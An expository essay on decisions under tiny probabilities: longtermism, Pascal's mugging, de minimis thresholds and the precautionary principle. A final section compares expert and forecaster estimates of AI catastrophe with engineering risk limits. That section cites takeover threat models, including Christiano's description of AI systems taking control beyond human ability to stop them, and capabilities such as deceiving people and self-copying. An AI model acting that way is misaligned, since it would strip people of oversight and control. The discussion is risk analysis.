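Small changes matter to *longtermism*, the view that the far future matters most morally because so many people may live in it. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine this view.

One objection to longtermism is that human extinction is too unlikely to worry about. Kosonen replies that, as with the raffle for cars, the answer depends on how someone lists the outcomes. Extinction from an asteroid on a particular day has a negligible probability, but extinction from some cause this century probably does not. Tail discounting doesn't depend on how the outcomes are listed, and it wouldn't ignore the risk of extinction either, because there are reasonable chances of both better futures than extinction and worse ones, such as a future with more suffering than happiness.

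Another objection is that the future looks enormous only if people count unlikely possibilities such as settling other planets. Kosonen therefore compares ways of spending $10,000 without them. According to a summary of the paper, the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, would save about 2.5 lives. For AI safety, Kosonen assumes a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction from AI over the next century and supposes that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it, or 1 in 100,000. The share of $10,000 is then 1 in 10 billion. If humanity lasts another 87,000 years, with 11 billion people alive at a time who each live for 80 years, there will be about 12 trillion future people. The expected number of lives saved is

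12 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,200

On the same assumptions, spending the money on pandemic prevention would reduce the risk by 1 in 50 trillion and save only 0.24 expected lives. Pandemic prevention would do better than bednets if humanity lasted a million years.

This is a good answer to the claim that longtermism needs a space-faring future, but the figure for AI safety depends on a guess about how much risk the money removes. If $1 billion removed a thousandth as much risk as assumed, the donation would save an expected 1.2 lives, and the bednets would be better.

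The hardest objection for Kosonen is that one person's chance of preventing extinction is itself small enough to ignore. She compares this to defending the Earth from an asteroid with a million interceptors, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of working. People who each controlled one interceptor and ignored chances below 1 in 10,000 would launch none, although launching them all would succeed more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Kosonen suggests that they should consider what the whole group can achieve. A commenter on the summary asks why someone who cares only about results should do that, since nobody controls what the others do. A government that controls all the interceptors doesn't face this problem.

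### Other ways to keep the wallet

Pascal could also refuse if his utility had an upper limit. If no number of happy days could be worth more than a million times his wallet, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of them would be worth at most a ten-billionth of the wallet, however many days the mugger promised.

But *bounded utility* has odd consequences. If the total value of happy lives has a limit, and people in distant galaxies already bring the total close to it, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty on Earth would achieve almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that the value of helping people here should depend on such remote facts, and Wilkinson makes a similar point about events in ancient Egypt. Bounded utility also allows fanaticism about small changes. If extinction is unlikely and the future will otherwise be close to the limit, saving a life adds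 very little in the most likely case, so a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can count for more.

Tarsney favours *incomplete preferences*. A person may have no preference between a sure improvement and a small change in probability, choose either, and then stay consistent with that choice. Such a person could accept 999 of the trader's swaps but would have to refuse the last one, because it would leave them certain to be worse off than at the start. This avoids the circle but still leaves the person very likely to lose years. After 999 swaps, they have a 99.9 per cent chance of 999 years, two fewer than at the start, and a 0.1 per cent chance of 2,000. Tarsney accepts that making so many swaps might be unreasonable, though not obviously irrational.

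Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep ordinary expected utility. Pascal could say that the probability of getting the reward falls faster than the promised reward grows, but the mugger could then change the story, perhaps by adding colleagues who promise rewards too. Pascal would have to keep revising his probabilities just to avoid paying. Hiller and Hasan think he should instead consider what might happen if he refuses. Some other stranger with magical powers might reward him for keeping his wallet, and he has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, so the two possibilities cancel out.

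But the opposing possibilities have to cancel almost exactly. With 1,000 quadrillion days at stake, Pascal should pay if the reward is more than 1 per cent likelier when he pays than when he refuses. The mugger can shrink that margin by promising more. Hiller and Hasan accept that Pascal should perhaps pay if the possibilities don't cancel, but add that someone with such powers would hardly need a wallet. That is a good reason to distrust this mugger, but it helps less with risks that have a known mechanism, where the possibilities may well not cancel.

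### One in a million

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2022) argues that, whichever theory is right, people needn't worry about Pascal's mugging when a risk is at least one in a million, because they already act on such risks. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the chance that a failure causes a fatal crash below one in a million per flight. Pilots still practise for engine failures, and nobody thinks they have been tricked into it. Astronomers look for asteroids that could end civilisation, although Lewis puts the chance of such an impact at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

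Lewis also roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking adds an 8 in a million risk of injury. Someone who did this every day for 70 years would have nearly a 1 in 5 chance of being hurt. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, similarly finds it hard to dismiss mainstream longtermist projects without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

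These examples show that a low probability is no reason to stop calculating. A precaution may still not be worth its cost, and Lewis allows that airlines may spend too much on safety.

Several commenters on the essay objected that the probability of a catastrophe may be well above one in a million while one person's chance of preventing it is far below that. On Kosonen's figures, a $10,000 donation to AI safety changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, which is 10,000 times smaller than Lewis's threshold. A $1 billion programme changes it by 1 in 100,000, which is above the threshold. The same work can therefore look like a Pascal's mugging to a donor but not to a government. Lewis partly anticipates this by suggesting that a risk should count if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

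In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), the mugger asks Pascal for a pint in a pub. He relies on the tiny effects that everyday actions could have on humanity's long-term future, rather than on magic.

Richard Chappell, a commenter on Lewis's essay, would look at the evidence for a probability instead of its size. If astronomers had good models showing that a new telescope would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, Chappell would accept the figure, but a made-up probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Kowalczyk, who defends fanaticism, shows how much even a small error can matter. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which comes to 1.25 expected lives. If the estimate could be wrong by 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, and the donor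 can't tell whether it would be better to save one person for certain.

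## How does a threshold limit the precautionary principle?

When nobody can estimate a probability reliably, officials may want a rule that doesn't require one. The best known is the *precautionary principle*, which began in German environmental law in the 1970s and later spread to international treaties. In one version, governments should restrict any activity that might plausibly cause a catastrophe, even without proof that it would. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, states a similar version for catastrophes that affect human health or the environment.

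Other versions demand much less. Under the Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is not a valid reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, point out that this only rules out a bad argument for delay. An official could accept it and still decide, for other reasons, not to act. The stronger version requires officials to act, so they need to know which dangers it applies to.

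### Why precaution needs a lower limit

Almost any act could lead to catastrophe by some imaginable route. In an example from Sandin and colleagues, someone takes a day off work and, through a long chain of accidents, causes a world war. If a bare possibility of catastrophe were enough to trigger the precautionary principle, it would forbid both taking the day off and going to work, which could cause a war just as easily. Swedish fishermen once complained that the principle would end all fishing.

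Restrictions can bring more realistic dangers too. A ban on pesticides in a poor country may protect the environment but also lead to crop failure and famine. If the banned pesticide damages nerves, farmers may replace it with one that causes cancer. Sandin and colleagues therefore want officials to apply the principle to their own precautions. But if every imaginable danger counts, applying it this way leaves officials with no permissible option.

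### A minimum probability or a minimum of evidence

One remedy is to combine the principle with a de minimis threshold. Officials would set aside dangers below some probability and take precautions against the rest. They would only need enough information to tell whether a danger's probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. Sandin, Peterson and their colleagues expect supporters of precaution to choose a lower threshold than other people would.

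The other remedy is to require a minimum of evidence, such as a plausible mechanism or worrying results in animals. Sweden's chemicals law of 1985 required a "reasonable scientific foundation" for precautions. Under the European Commission's guidance of 2000, quoted in *The Precautionary Principle* (2019), the principle applies only once someone has identified potentially dangerous effects and scientists cannot yet determine the risk with enough certainty. This suits the principle's original purpose, which according to the OECD was to protect the environment where a full risk or cost-benefit analysis was not practical.

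A requirement for evidence and a probability threshold can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose toxicologists know exactly how a food dye causes cancer, and good data put the lifetime risk at one in a billion. Officials who required only good evidence of harm would have to restrict the dye, while officials who used a threshold of one in a million would leave it alone. The threshold leads to the better decision here, because even if all 330 million Americans ate the dye, the expected number of cancers over their lifetimes would be only 0.33.

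Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, is a harder case for a threshold. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2019) notes that nobody can list all its possible effects. An official who relies on a probability threshold therefore has no probability to compare with it, and might wrongly treat this as a reason to do nothing. If the official asks for evidence instead, they can act on a specific worry, such as a disruption of rainfall.

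A requirement for evidence still excludes harms that nobody has thought of, and these may be the main worry about a new technology. Geoengineering might also prevent a climate catastrophe, so precaution gives reasons both for and against using it.

### Whose catastrophe, and how sure?

Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, describe two puzzles for supporters of the principle, one of which is whether officials should act on weaker evidence when the possible damage is worse. If officials require the same standard of evidence for every danger, they can't explain why a possible catastrophe deserves special treatment, but if the standard depends on the damage, somebody has to judge how bad the damage would be.

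Suppose a building project in Alaska might wipe out a species of salmon. An environmental agency would call this severe, but the construction company would not. If damage counted as severe whenever one person was alarmed by it, almost any damage would qualify. Averaging opinions doesn't help much either, because companies tend to play down the damage and agencies to play it up, whatever the facts. Carter and Peterson conclude that the precautionary principle needs a further rule about whose judgement counts, and they find no satisfactory one.

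Builders and regulators can struggle to agree on how bad it would be to harm salmon, or the rare cave spider that held up a $15 million highway project in Texas in 2012. This matters less for the worst catastrophes, since both can agree that a million deaths would be terrible.

The other puzzle concerns the de minimis threshold itself. Suppose an analyst estimates that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer, but is only 1 per cent sure that the estimate is right. Multiplying the two numbers gives

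0.01 × 0.000000001 = 0.00000000001

or 1 in 100 billion. The less the analyst trusts the estimate, the smaller the risk appears, which is clearly wrong. Multiplying the analyst's confidence by the chance that the substance is *safe* does make doubt count against it, but Carter and Peterson see no principled reason to prefer that calculation.

The multiplication goes wrong because it leaves out what happens if the estimate is mistaken. The formula that Ord and colleagues used for flawed arguments includes this. If the risk would be 1 in 10,000 in that case, the total is

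0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. Doubt now raises the risk, as it should, although the figure of 1 in 10,000 is itself a guess.

Officials could instead set separate limits for the probability and for their confidence in it. Suppose they ignore a risk only if the estimate is below one in a million and they are at least 95 per cent confident in it. They would ignore a risk of 0.9 in a million if they were 95 per cent confident in the estimate, but not a risk of one in a trillion if they were 94.9 per cent confident. Carter and Peterson think such a small difference in confidence should not outweigh such a large difference in probability. They also ask why officials should stop there, since officials could also be unsure how confident to be.

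Often nobody knows which side of the threshold a danger is on. Suppose experts think a new microbe is probably harmless, but see a 10 per cent chance that it is a dangerous type. If it is, releasing it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a deadly epidemic. The overall probability of an epidemic is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times a threshold of one in a million. To get below the threshold, the experts would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the microbe is harmless. With a threshold this low, a danger usually ends up above it when there is serious doubt about which side it is on.

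But if doubt alone were enough, the day off work would count as a danger again. Officials therefore need both limits. They can first ask for some evidence that a danger is real, then use a probability threshold to set aside dangers they understand well enough to judge very unlikely.

### Trading a little safety for other goods

Most supporters of precaution accept that a large enough benefit can justify a slightly higher chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson, who wrote the earlier critique of de minimis rules with Lundgren, gives the example of AI research, which many people support despite warnings of catastrophe because it could reduce road deaths and make diagnoses more accurate. He proves that such trade-offs are very hard to allow under a precautionary rule. His proofs require only judgements that one outcome is more likely than another, not exact probabilities.

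He begins with a rule that ignores small *differences* in risk. It requires an official to choose the safer of two policies if the other is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a difference of 1 in 1,000 is enough, and a government considers ten successive changes to its farming policy. Each change adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe and brings a benefit large enough to make up for it. The government should then consider each policy at least as good as the one before, and so the last at least as good as the first. But the last is 1 in 1,000 more likely to cause a catastrophe, so the rule requires the government to prefer the first. This conflicts with *transitivity*, the requirement that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

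A threshold on the total probability avoids this conflict. An official must then prefer a policy whose chance of catastrophe is at or below the threshold to one whose chance is above it. But if a danger is exactly at the threshold, no benefit can justify even the slightest increase.

The threshold also causes trouble when officials divide a decision into parts. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a regulator is considering new pesticides for two crops. Each would greatly improve harvests but raise the risk of the same catastrophe. The pesticides don't interact.

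| Decision | Risk with old pesticides | Risk with new pesticides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crop alone | 0.1 in a million | 0.6 in a million | New |
| Second crop alone | 0.1 in a million | 0.6 in a million | New |
| Both crops together | 0.2 in a million | 1.2 in a million | Old |

The regulator approves each new pesticide separately but must reject the two together. Stefánsson thinks a good rule should not allow this conflict, because an option that is at least as good as another in every part should be at least as good overall when the parts don't affect each other. To avoid the conflict, the regulator would again have to foresee every later application. A threshold therefore avoids his first result but not his second.

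Supporters of precaution could refuse all trade-offs between catastrophes and ordinary goods. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to take seriously, although Boyer-Kassem thinks it may be close to what the principle is about. Supporters could also reply that the principle is for cases of deep uncertainty, or for harms and benefits that nobody can compare, which Peterson's earlier proofs of this kind did not cover. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends Peterson's results to both. Stefánsson's own results don't apply if people cannot compare likelihoods at all, but he thinks this almost never happens.

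A regulator could set one risk limit for all pesticides together and subtract each approved pesticide's risk from it. That would keep the total risk down, but the regulator might reject a useful pesticide only because its maker applied late. Weighing every increase in risk against its benefits would avoid both of Stefánsson's problems, but it would also turn the precautionary principle into ordinary expected utility theory.

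### Fear without probability

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) worries that people already give too little attention to likelihood. *Probability neglect* means reacting to how terrible an outcome would be, with little regard for how likely it is. In one study he describes, people said how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median was $1 if the chance of the penalty was 1 per cent and $18 if it was 99 per cent. Other people would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance.

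Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a gruesome description of the cancer.

| Description | Average payment, risk of 1 in a million | Average payment, risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 |
| Gruesome | $133 | $241 |

A risk ten times as large raised the average payment by a factor of 2.7 with the plain description and 1.8 with the gruesome one. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports a later arsenic experiment with a vivid description, in which a tenfold change in the risk made no difference to what people would pay.

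The evidence that strong feelings cause the neglect is mixed. The paper with the shock study also reported an experiment with 40 participants, in which 70 per cent preferred a 1 per cent chance of a kiss from a favourite film star to the same chance of $50, but only 35 per cent chose the kiss when either prize was certain. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this experiment with 7,218 people and found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 47 per cent choosing the kiss when the prizes were uncertain and 51 per cent when they were certain. They did not repeat the shock study.

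People can have trouble with small probabilities even when they aren't afraid. In another study that Sunstein cites, people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Neglecting probability can also make people too relaxed. When researchers put the chance of dying in a car accident at 1 in 4 million per trip, 90 per cent of people said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, or about two a day for 55 years, that risk adds up to 1 in 100.

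A threshold can protect against panic by making officials ask how likely a danger is before they spend money on it. Sunstein sees the significant risk requirement from the Benzene case as this kind of safeguard. But he accepts that when nobody can assign probabilities, it may be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thought the public's fear after the anthrax letters of 2001 was out of proportion, but he didn't object to extensive precautions, because nobody knew how likely a major health disaster was.

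### Who should have to show it?

In the Benzene case, the Supreme Court required the regulator to show that the risk was significant, whereas aircraft certifiers require the manufacturer to show that a failure is improbable enough. The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, because whoever bears it will then usually lose.

Sandin and colleagues note that scientists generally consider it worse to announce an effect that doesn't exist than to miss a real one. But for an official, mistaking a very poisonous substance for a harmless one may be the worse error. They quote the philosopher Richard Rudner, who held that how sure people need to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be".

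It seems fair to ask critics of an activity to first describe how it could lead to catastrophe and offer some evidence, because a company could never finish ruling out every danger anyone could imagine. Once they have, the company should have to show that the probability is below the threshold, since it will profit from the activity, and it usually has the best data and decides which tests to run. If the regulator had to prove the danger instead, the company would benefit from not looking for it or from keeping quiet about what it found. TEPCO, for example, had its estimate of a 15.7-metre wave for about three years before giving it to the regulator.

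The company's figures would still need an independent check, because they could be false, as the earthquake data at Hamaoka were. Since no practical test can confirm a very low probability, the company may have to begin with small trials that it can stop.

When the possible harm is limited and reversible, it is more reasonable to make the regulator prove its case, because officials can correct a mistake later. If a restriction could itself be catastrophic, as a pesticide ban might be in a country close to famine, its supporters should have to meet the same standard as the company.

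## Where do estimates of AI catastrophe fall relative to these thresholds?

Any comparison of AI catastrophe risk with a de minimis threshold has to start from what experts and forecasters believe, because there are no past cases to count and nobody can run trials. Their estimates range from below 1 in 10,000 to near certainty, partly because the people making them are considering different outcomes and time periods.

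### Panels of experts and forecasters

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. Each expert rated only those they knew about, dividing their probability among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

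If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5 per cent, for AI with "dangerous capabilities" such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself. The experts estimated that cost-effective precautions would reduce this to about 12 per cent but leave all 24 risks at 5 per cent or more. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against adding the figures together because the categories overlap.

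Other researchers have asked about much larger disasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. In May and June 2026, its members estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. They considered a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table compares their median answers, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, with the results of a tournament the institute ran in 2022.

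| Forecasters (median) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

In 2022, superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of forecasting on shorter-range questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median was about 3 per cent.

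In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a broader question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question did not specify a time frame. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent across 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures.

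### From Christiano to LeCun

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November 2026 podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen and pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), he put the chance over three years near 50 per cent if AI companies do nothing to prevent a takeover.

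In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover: AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover needn't kill anyone, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

Two months earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The figure appears in a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10 per cent risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

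Some estimates have no stated time period. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, at 99.99 per cent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent, and Elon Musk at around 20 per cent. The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks any figure is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives his estimate as below 0.01 per cent.

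### One scale

To compare these figures with yearly limits, suppose the risk is the same every year. If P is the total probability over n years, the yearly probability is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Spread evenly over time, a 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2 per cent a year, 5 per cent by 2100 is about 7 in 10,000 a year, and the 2022 superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 5 in 100,000 a year. The risk is unlikely to be so even. It may be very low until AI reaches some level of ability and then rise sharply, in which case the average understates the danger in the worst years.

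| Chance per year | Estimate of AI catastrophe | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Takeover (Christiano, next 12 months) | |
| 1 in 21 | A million deaths or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities (Saeri and colleagues, no new precautions) | |
| Over 1 in 100 | Everyone killed (Hubinger, within a decade) | |
| 1 in 700 | A tenth of humanity killed (LEAP, rapid progress, by 2100) | |
| 1 in 1,500 | Extinction or disempowerment (2023 survey, if by 2100) | |
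| 1 in 2,600 | Extinction (AI experts, 2022, by 2100) | |
| 1 in 3,700 | A tenth of humanity killed (LEAP, slow progress, by 2100) | |
| 1 in 10,000 | | HSE's limit for a risk imposed on a member of the public |
| 1 in 20,000 | Extinction (superforecasters, 2022, by 2100) | |
| 1 in 100,000 | | US benchmark for a large early release, per reactor |
| Below 1 in 740,000 | "Doom" (LeCun, if by 2100) | |
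| 1 in a million | | HSE's "broadly acceptable" level |
| 1 in 20 million | | One "extremely improbable" aircraft failure, for a passenger who flies 50 hours a year |
| 1 in 70 million | | Lifetime cancer risk of one in a million |
| 1 in 800 billion | | British criterion for industrial accidents, extended to 8 billion deaths |

HSE's limits for individuals apply directly to estimates of extinction. If all of the 2023 median meant extinction, it would be nearly seven times the highest risk that HSE would normally let an industry impose on the public. The superforecasters' figure is half that limit, so HSE would call it tolerable only if nobody could reasonably reduce it further.

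Smaller catastrophes look less alarming when measured by the risk to each person. If each catastrophe in the Delphi study killed exactly a million people, or 1 in 8,000 of the world's population, the highest estimate would give each person a risk of about 6 in a million a year. But the British criterion for accidents, extended in the same way, would allow an event that kills a million people at most once in 100 million years. The experts' highest estimate is almost 5 million times that limit. Saeri and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance over five years would be "intolerable" under many frameworks.

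### How sure a sceptic would have to be

A sceptic might reply that the high estimates are simply wrong. But someone who is only fairly sure of this still faces a risk well above most of the thresholds. Suppose a sceptic thinks AI cannot cause extinction, but allows a 1 per cent chance that the people who put it at 10 per cent by 2100 are right. The total is

0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. Over 74 years that is about 14 in a million a year, which is 14 times HSE's broadly acceptable level. To get down to one in a million a year, the sceptic could give the worried view no more than about a 1 in 1,350 chance of being right. To get down to one in a million for the whole period, the most would be 1 in 100,000.

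In the 2022 tournament, about one forecaster in 20 put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below one in a million, not counting seven who answered zero. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is a much weaker claim. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity a 4 per cent chance by 2100, or about 5 in 10,000 a year. Doom from AI would have to be 500 times less likely than that to reach one in a million a year.

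High estimates have a large effect on this weighted average. A worried person who gives the sceptics an even chance of being right halves their estimate, from 10 per cent to 5, whereas a sceptic who gives the worried view a 1 per cent chance goes from zero to 1 in 1,000. People who combine forecasts often average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives high estimates much less influence. With 99 per cent of the weight on one in a million and 1 per cent on 10 per cent, that method gives about 1.1 in a million. It can be a good way to summarise a panel, but a single person who doesn't know which of two views is true has to weight each estimate by its chance of being right and add the results, as Ord and colleagues did for arguments that might contain a mistake.

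The sceptic can fairly object to the 1 per cent, because not every alarming claim deserves that probability. Anyone who gave it to all of them could be exploited with invented threats, as in Pascal's mugging. A claim needs evidence and a plausible mechanism to justify it. In this case, some of the people making the claim build the systems in question, and they can describe how control might be lost. The sceptic may still find their account unconvincing, but would need a very good argument to put the chance that it is right below 1 in 100,000.

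### Opinions and failure rates

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy because they rest only on forecasters' judgement. Aircraft engineers can start from records of how often parts fail, but AI forecasters have no set of similar past events from which to take a rate and no accepted theory from which to calculate one. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

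A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 in 100 chance to disasters that really have a 1 in 1,000 chance. It would take about 300 independent questions without a single disaster to show that the estimates were too high, and few forecasters have answered that many questions about events so rare. Hinton told CNN that people who give such numbers are offering "their gut feeling". Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as expert belief and not as calibrated frequencies. Even reporting the answers correctly can be hard. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an early LEAP report after readers found that it had misdescribed the answers to one question. (Narayanan is himself one of LEAP's authors, so he evidently sees some use in collecting forecasts.)

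This objection rules out precise comparisons. It would be silly to say that AI is exactly 700 times too dangerous, or to choose a policy because the risk is 5 per cent rather than 3. Engineers also use judgement, but they base their figures on those records, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable records.

A de minimis rule requires less precision, though, because officials only need to know which side of the threshold a risk is on. The researchers' 2023 median would have to be nearly 700 times too high for the true risk to be below one in a million a year, and the 2022 superforecasters' estimate about 50 times too high. Errors that large are quite possible when people are guessing. But estimates too unreliable to show that the risk is high can't show that it is negligible either. Their unreliability is a reason to look for better evidence about how the systems behave, and it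 doesn't justify leaving the risk out of a decision.

### Which catastrophe, and whose opinion

Estimates of AI "catastrophe" refer to very different events. LEAP's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They put the chance of the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date at 1 per cent in the slow scenario and 5 per cent in the rapid one. The Delphi study's category also includes purely financial disasters, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Its figures therefore can't be used as the probability of mass death. Christiano's 10 per cent has no exact counterpart in the table because no engineering threshold covers a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive.

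Estimates also depend on who is asked. When researchers adapted the 2023 question for people attending a debate at Harvard, the median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the AI researchers' figure. People who choose to attend such an event, or to join a study of AI risk, are probably more worried than average. The experts in the Delphi study also rated only their own specialities, where they may see danger most readily.

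Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the 2023 survey framed its questions. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the results of the 2022 tournament, one contributor said the team had been surprised by how much the public's answers changed depending on whether people gave percentages or odds. Someone used to percentages may write "1 per cent" to mean "hardly any chance", but 1 per cent is 10,000 times one in a million.

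University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that their answers suggested little concern about extinction. These answers don't show how likely the researchers think extinction is, because someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

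These biases are good reasons to distrust the highest averages. They explain less of the superforecasters' estimates, because the organisers chose that group for its forecasting record, not its interest in AI. The superforecasters' figure for extinction is still about 50 times HSE's broadly acceptable level.

### What the benefits could justify

The same British survey found that 54 per cent of AI researchers expected more benefits than risks, while only 9 per cent expected more risks than benefits (reported in Tech Brew, 2025). People take large risks for large benefits. For example, the oil company engineer who wrote for MIRI points out that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission.

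If AI prevented enough deaths, even a substantial risk might be worth taking. An extinction risk of 7 in 10,000 a year amounts to 5.6 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. About 60 million people die each year, so AI would offset those expected deaths if it prevented about one death in 11. This calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and it assumes that people couldn't get the same benefits more safely by waiting.

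AI might also help prevent other disasters, but LEAP's experts don't seem to expect much from this. In the rapid scenario their median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15 per cent, against 10 per cent for AI alone, which leaves roughly 5 per cent for everything else. In the slow scenario they attributed about 30 per cent of the total to AI. If AI's share is 2 per cent, the total is about 7 per cent, and again roughly 5 per cent is left. (This is only a rough check, since medians don't add up exactly.)

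Anyone who defends AI by its benefits is arguing that the risk is acceptable, and no longer that it is de minimis. That defense requires weighing the benefits against the danger and asking whether a safer route exists. Unlike astronauts, most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have not agreed to the risk.

### One developer among many

An estimate for the whole world doesn't measure how much risk any one company adds. Suppose ten developers contribute equally to a risk of 7 in 10,000 a year. Each one's share is 7 in 100,000, which is still 70 times the one in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. With 700 equal developers, each share would fall to one in a million, but the total risk would still be 7 in 10,000.

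A company can reply that its share of the risk differs from the amount it could remove by stopping, since its rivals might continue and the total might barely fall. This is a serious point about what one company can achieve alone, but a certifier doesn't excuse a dangerous part because many other parts of the aircraft could also fail. Dividing a limit on total risk among its sources, as the British regulators did for aircraft, requires someone with authority over all of them.

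No one has that authority over AI worldwide, but a few actors can substantially change the total risk. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft. He admits that few people share this view, but he told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one.

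## Has anyone set a probability limit for AI catastrophe?

Aircraft and reactor regulators limit how probable a disaster may be. AI developers instead mostly use *capability thresholds*, which specify the abilities that require a company to add safeguards to a model. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

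*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a limit on the probability of harm: the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

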